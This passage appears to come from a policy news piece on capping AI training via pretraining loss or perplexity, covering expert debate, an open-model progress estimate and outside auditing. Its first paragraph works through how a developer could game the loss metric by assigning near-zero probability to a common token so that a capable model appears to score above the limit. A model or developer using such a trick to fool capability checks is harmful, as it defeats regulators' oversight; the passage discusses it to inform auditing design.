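Deliberate manipulation is harder to solve. Larsen and colleagues observe that a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to a letter that sometimes appears. An auditor would notice this, but a subtler version could work. Suppose a developer makes its model give a probability of e^−100 to a token that makes up one in every thousand tokens. That adds about 0.1 to the average loss, so a model with a true loss of 0.68 would score about 0.78 and appear safely above the limit.

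To catch this, auditors would have to inspect the training data and methods, and perhaps train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. They would also have to judge borderline cases, such as a company that changes how it divides text for ordinary engineering reasons.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied to Pachocki on 4 December. He welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit because it is easy to game and does not account for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on a capability index that The Rupture Brief quotes from his post.

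Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable. A limit on pretraining loss set slightly below GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of OpenAI's other progress until late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He compared 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and adjusted their perplexity for differences in tokens. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same perplexity, and by 13.3 points a year among the best open models. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. The 95 percent interval for the share of progress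 that would continue is 35 to 75 percent.

The estimate comes from a period without a limit, when developers could also improve pretraining. If only pretraining were limited, Kaplan expects they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous. If they do, more than half of the progress could continue. A compute rule that leaves out one stage of training creates the same incentive.

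Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that developers could not use while the limit was in force. If a company then broke the agreement, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump quickly. They would still welcome a perplexity limit, preferably with restrictions on research into new methods, because it would gain time and the industry could correct the limit's flaws later.

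The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan favours outside checks, including independent testers and evaluators who work inside the laboratories, and that he thinks regulatory scrutiny might deter companies from gaming the score. Neither of OpenAI's two essays provides for an outside verifier. The evaluators that AB 1 would place inside large developers could fill that role if the state gave them access to the training data as well as the finished model.
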